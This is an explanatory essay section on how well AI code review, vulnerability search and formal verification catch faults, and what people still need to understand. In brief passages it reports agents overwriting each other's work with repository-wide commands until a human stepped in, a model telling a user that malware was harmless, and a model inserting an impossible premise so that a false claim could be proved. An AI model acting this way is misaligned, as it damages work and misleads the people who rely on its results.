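Finding a particular fault seems to be harder than rejecting a bad patch. In Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, the best systems found about a third of the known defects in a set of pull requests, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), by the makers of a review tool of the same name, measured both the share of known problems found and the share of comments that matched one:

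| Reviewer | Known problems found | Comments that matched a known problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview, with various models | 12–20% | 25–38% |
| Claude Code, with Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max | 23–29% | 7–8% |
| Claude Code, with Claude 4.8 Opus | 13% | 16% |

At a match rate of 8%, a maintainer would read about 12 comments for each one that matches a known problem. Some of the other 11 may describe real problems missing from the reference list. These models are also older than the ones Shen and colleagues tested.

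A better model won't necessarily know what a project's maintainers want. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 54% of developers said AI comments were incomplete at least half the time. Developers also blamed some incorrect comments on project knowledge that nobody had written down. A reviewer would accept Ben's 168 hours if nobody had documented in the repository that members expect the same time on the clock each week.

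### Do models miss the mistakes that models make?

Using several AI reviewers helps much more if they miss different faults. If two reviewers each miss 45% of wrong patches and their misses are unrelated, about 20% of wrong patches will get past both (0.45 × 0.45). If they always miss the same patches, 45% will still get past both.

Bun's reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, and they caught real bugs, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. But regressions still got through, even though two of these reviewers checked every translated line before the agents committed it. Sumner did not compare these reviewers with another company's model, which might have caught more of the regressions or missed the same ones.

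Shen and colleagues did not test self-review either, since their patches came from many agents, but they cite earlier research showing that models rate their own work higher when judging open-ended answers. In their experiment, Opus also accepted wrong patches more often when it had memorized the official fix, which suggests that training data may affect reviews.

AI audits probably miss some faults by chance. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) found that repeated AI audits of the same code turned up partly different faults, so several audits found more than one did. Repetition won't correct an error that the model makes every time, such as treating every week as 168 hours long. A model from another company might catch it, although different companies' models share some errors, including some invented package names.

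A direct test would have several models write code for the same tasks and then review all of the code, including their own. If each model missed more faults in its own code than in equally difficult code by the others, projects would have good reason to use a different model for review. For now, using a different model is a sensible precaution, but how much it helps is unknown.

### AI vulnerability search

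An AI search for vulnerabilities examines code that a project has already accepted. In an update on its Glasswing security project, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and found what it estimated to be 6,202 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%).

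That is far more accurate than the review comments above, and it means that most reports deserve a maintainer's time, though they take a lot of it. But the figure measures only how many reported flaws are real, and an auditor also needs to know which flaws the search missed.

Comparing two searches can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose two models each find 20 flaws in the calendar package, and 10 of the flaws are the same. The first model found half of the flaws that the second one found. If all flaws are equally easy to find, it probably found half of all the flaws, which makes the total about 40. Together the models found 30, so about 10 remain. If both models tend to overlook the same kind of flaw, the true number is higher.

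A search for bugs can be more systematic if the agent has to define exactly what each function does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. The accepted translations cover about 16% of CPython.

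### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. A small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because the checker will reject any false step a model produces.

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied the method to 123 open-source libraries in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). They started from fuzz harnesses, small programs that developers had already written for fuzzing, which means feeding a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a failure. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps:

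1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds checks that turn memory errors into crashes.
2. A tool combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement to prove. The statement is that the program ends normally, without a crash, for every input smaller than 64 MB.
3. Claude writes a proof, which the proof checker Rocq accepts or rejects.
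4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the tool generates a new statement for the patched program.

The project produced proofs for 239 harnesses, which took a few weeks according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, which nobody needs to read. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026).

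By comparison, seL4, the core of an operating system with only about 8,700 lines of C, took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. But its proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification describes, whereas most of the library proofs show only that a program doesn't crash when someone uses the library in one particular way. Some harnesses check more, such as that a file is unchanged after compression and decompression.

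Much of the work on seL4 also went into deciding what to prove. The library project avoided that work by reusing existing tests, so "weeks instead of 20 years" overstates how much less effort a proof like seL4's now takes.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that AI can help prove deeper properties. With human guidance on the specifications, AI agents proved security properties of the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One is that stealing today's keys does not reveal yesterday's messages. The proofs cover the library's unmodified machine code, not just its design.

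### A true proof about a broken library

Lim and colleagues use a small example library to show what a harness can leave out. The library returns data in pieces. Suppose a program gives it 64 bytes and asks for 40 at a time. The second request should return only the 24 bytes that remain, but the library checks each request against the full 64. It therefore copies 40 bytes, the last 16 of them from unrelated memory.

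The library has a fault that appears only on the second read, so any ordinary program that reads twice will trigger it. The library's harness opens the data, reads once and stops. A proof that this harness never crashes, for any input up to 64 MB, is therefore correct but does not cover the fault. Someone who saw the library labelled "verified" and did not read the harness could easily miss this.

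Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. Users would learn far more from proofs about these harnesses, but the proofs are harder to write because they have to cover sequences of any length.

Every proof also has a limited scope. The Anthropic proofs don't cover multithreaded programs, libraries loaded at run time, or faulty hardware. A test described on kirancodes.me examined lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. In 105 million runs, the test found no memory errors in the program's own code. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that the test did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover.

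A proof of memory safety does not protect against deliberate sabotage. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had agents prove memory safety for parts of liblzma, the xz library that Jia Tan compromised. Their proofs would not have exposed the backdoor, because it was not in the source code of the functions they verified.

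### Reading the specification instead of the code

When a proof shows that code meets its specification, an auditor can check whether the specification is right instead of checking the code against it. This usually means much less reading. The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines but depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), agents wrote most of the proof for a processor design, and people reviewed about 500 lines of definitions.

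Those lines need closer attention than ordinary code because no checker can verify that they express what people want. For example, Ben's agent could correctly prove that every weekly booking starts exactly 168 hours after the last, but members would still arrive at the wrong time when the clocks change.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects examples of formal verification going wrong when a language model writes the specification. In one, researchers asked a model to formally express the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so a proof checker would accept 51 as the answer.

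Researchers also asked Claude for a formal description of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude reproduced the description in a well-known research paper, but that description had little to do with how etcd works. In the same benchmark, leading models scored almost 100% on correct syntax but about 46% on matching the real program. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, which benefits if specifications need experts, but these figures come from independent studies.

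AI can help with specifications too. In the processor project, agents noticed a mistake in one specification and proposed the right correction. They could do this because a second specification described what the processor should do. There would be no such reference to reveal a mistaken idea about what Ana's members want. Model reviewers are also an uncertain safeguard. In one study cited by Tolmach and Klaus, they missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that other models had written.

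### Was reading ever a reliable audit?

Holding automated checks to a strict standard makes sense only if human reading meets it, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how reviewers easily spot obvious errors but often cannot tell subtle logical errors from correct code. They miss more when a change mixes unrelated tasks. People had maintained the 123 libraries for years without finding the bugs that Claude found. Duma and colleagues also showed that most human-written changes get no visible human review either.

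Kleppmann would rather have a proof that AI-written code is correct than have people review it, and would prefer AI-written code with such a proof to handwritten code. The case for proof is convincing for properties that someone can state precisely, such as never reading past the end of a file, because a proof covers billions of inputs that no reader would think of.

The argument is weaker for the other benefits of reading. Someone who reads a change may miss its bugs but still learn how the program works, or realize that the project doesn't need the change.

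### What people still need to understand

Several decisions at Bun depended on Sumner's knowledge of the program. For example, he chose to translate the code from Zig to Rust almost line by line so that his team could still maintain it, although agents could have written a more natural Rust program. He argues that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust code. That seems plausible for a faithful translation, but a new program written by agents has no earlier version that people already know.

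About two minutes into the main run, the agents began to undo each other's work with commands that affected the whole repository. Sumner noticed and had to change their instructions. Human understanding matters even more when a tool is confidently wrong, as Claude was when it told Callum McMahon that the LiteLLM malware was harmless.

Someone also has to take responsibility for the result, as the Linux kernel's rules require. Ana can sign off on the weekly bookings feature without having read every line, but she needs to know that bookings follow local time, which test or proof confirms this, and how to switch the feature off if it fails.

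There is little direct evidence on whether developers understand the AI-written code they accept. Maintainers of Zig and DataFusion describe contributors who passed questions on to a model, but these are complaints about the people who submit code and don't measure how well the people who merge it understand it. In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, developers extended AI-assisted code about as quickly as other code, but those developers had to study the code for the task and had not accepted it themselves.

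A better test would assess maintainers a month after they merged an AI-written change. They would predict what the code does in an unusual case, such as a booking on the night the clocks change, and then repair a fault in it without AI. Comparing their results with those for hand-written changes of similar size would show whether accepting AI-written code leaves people knowing less about their own projects.
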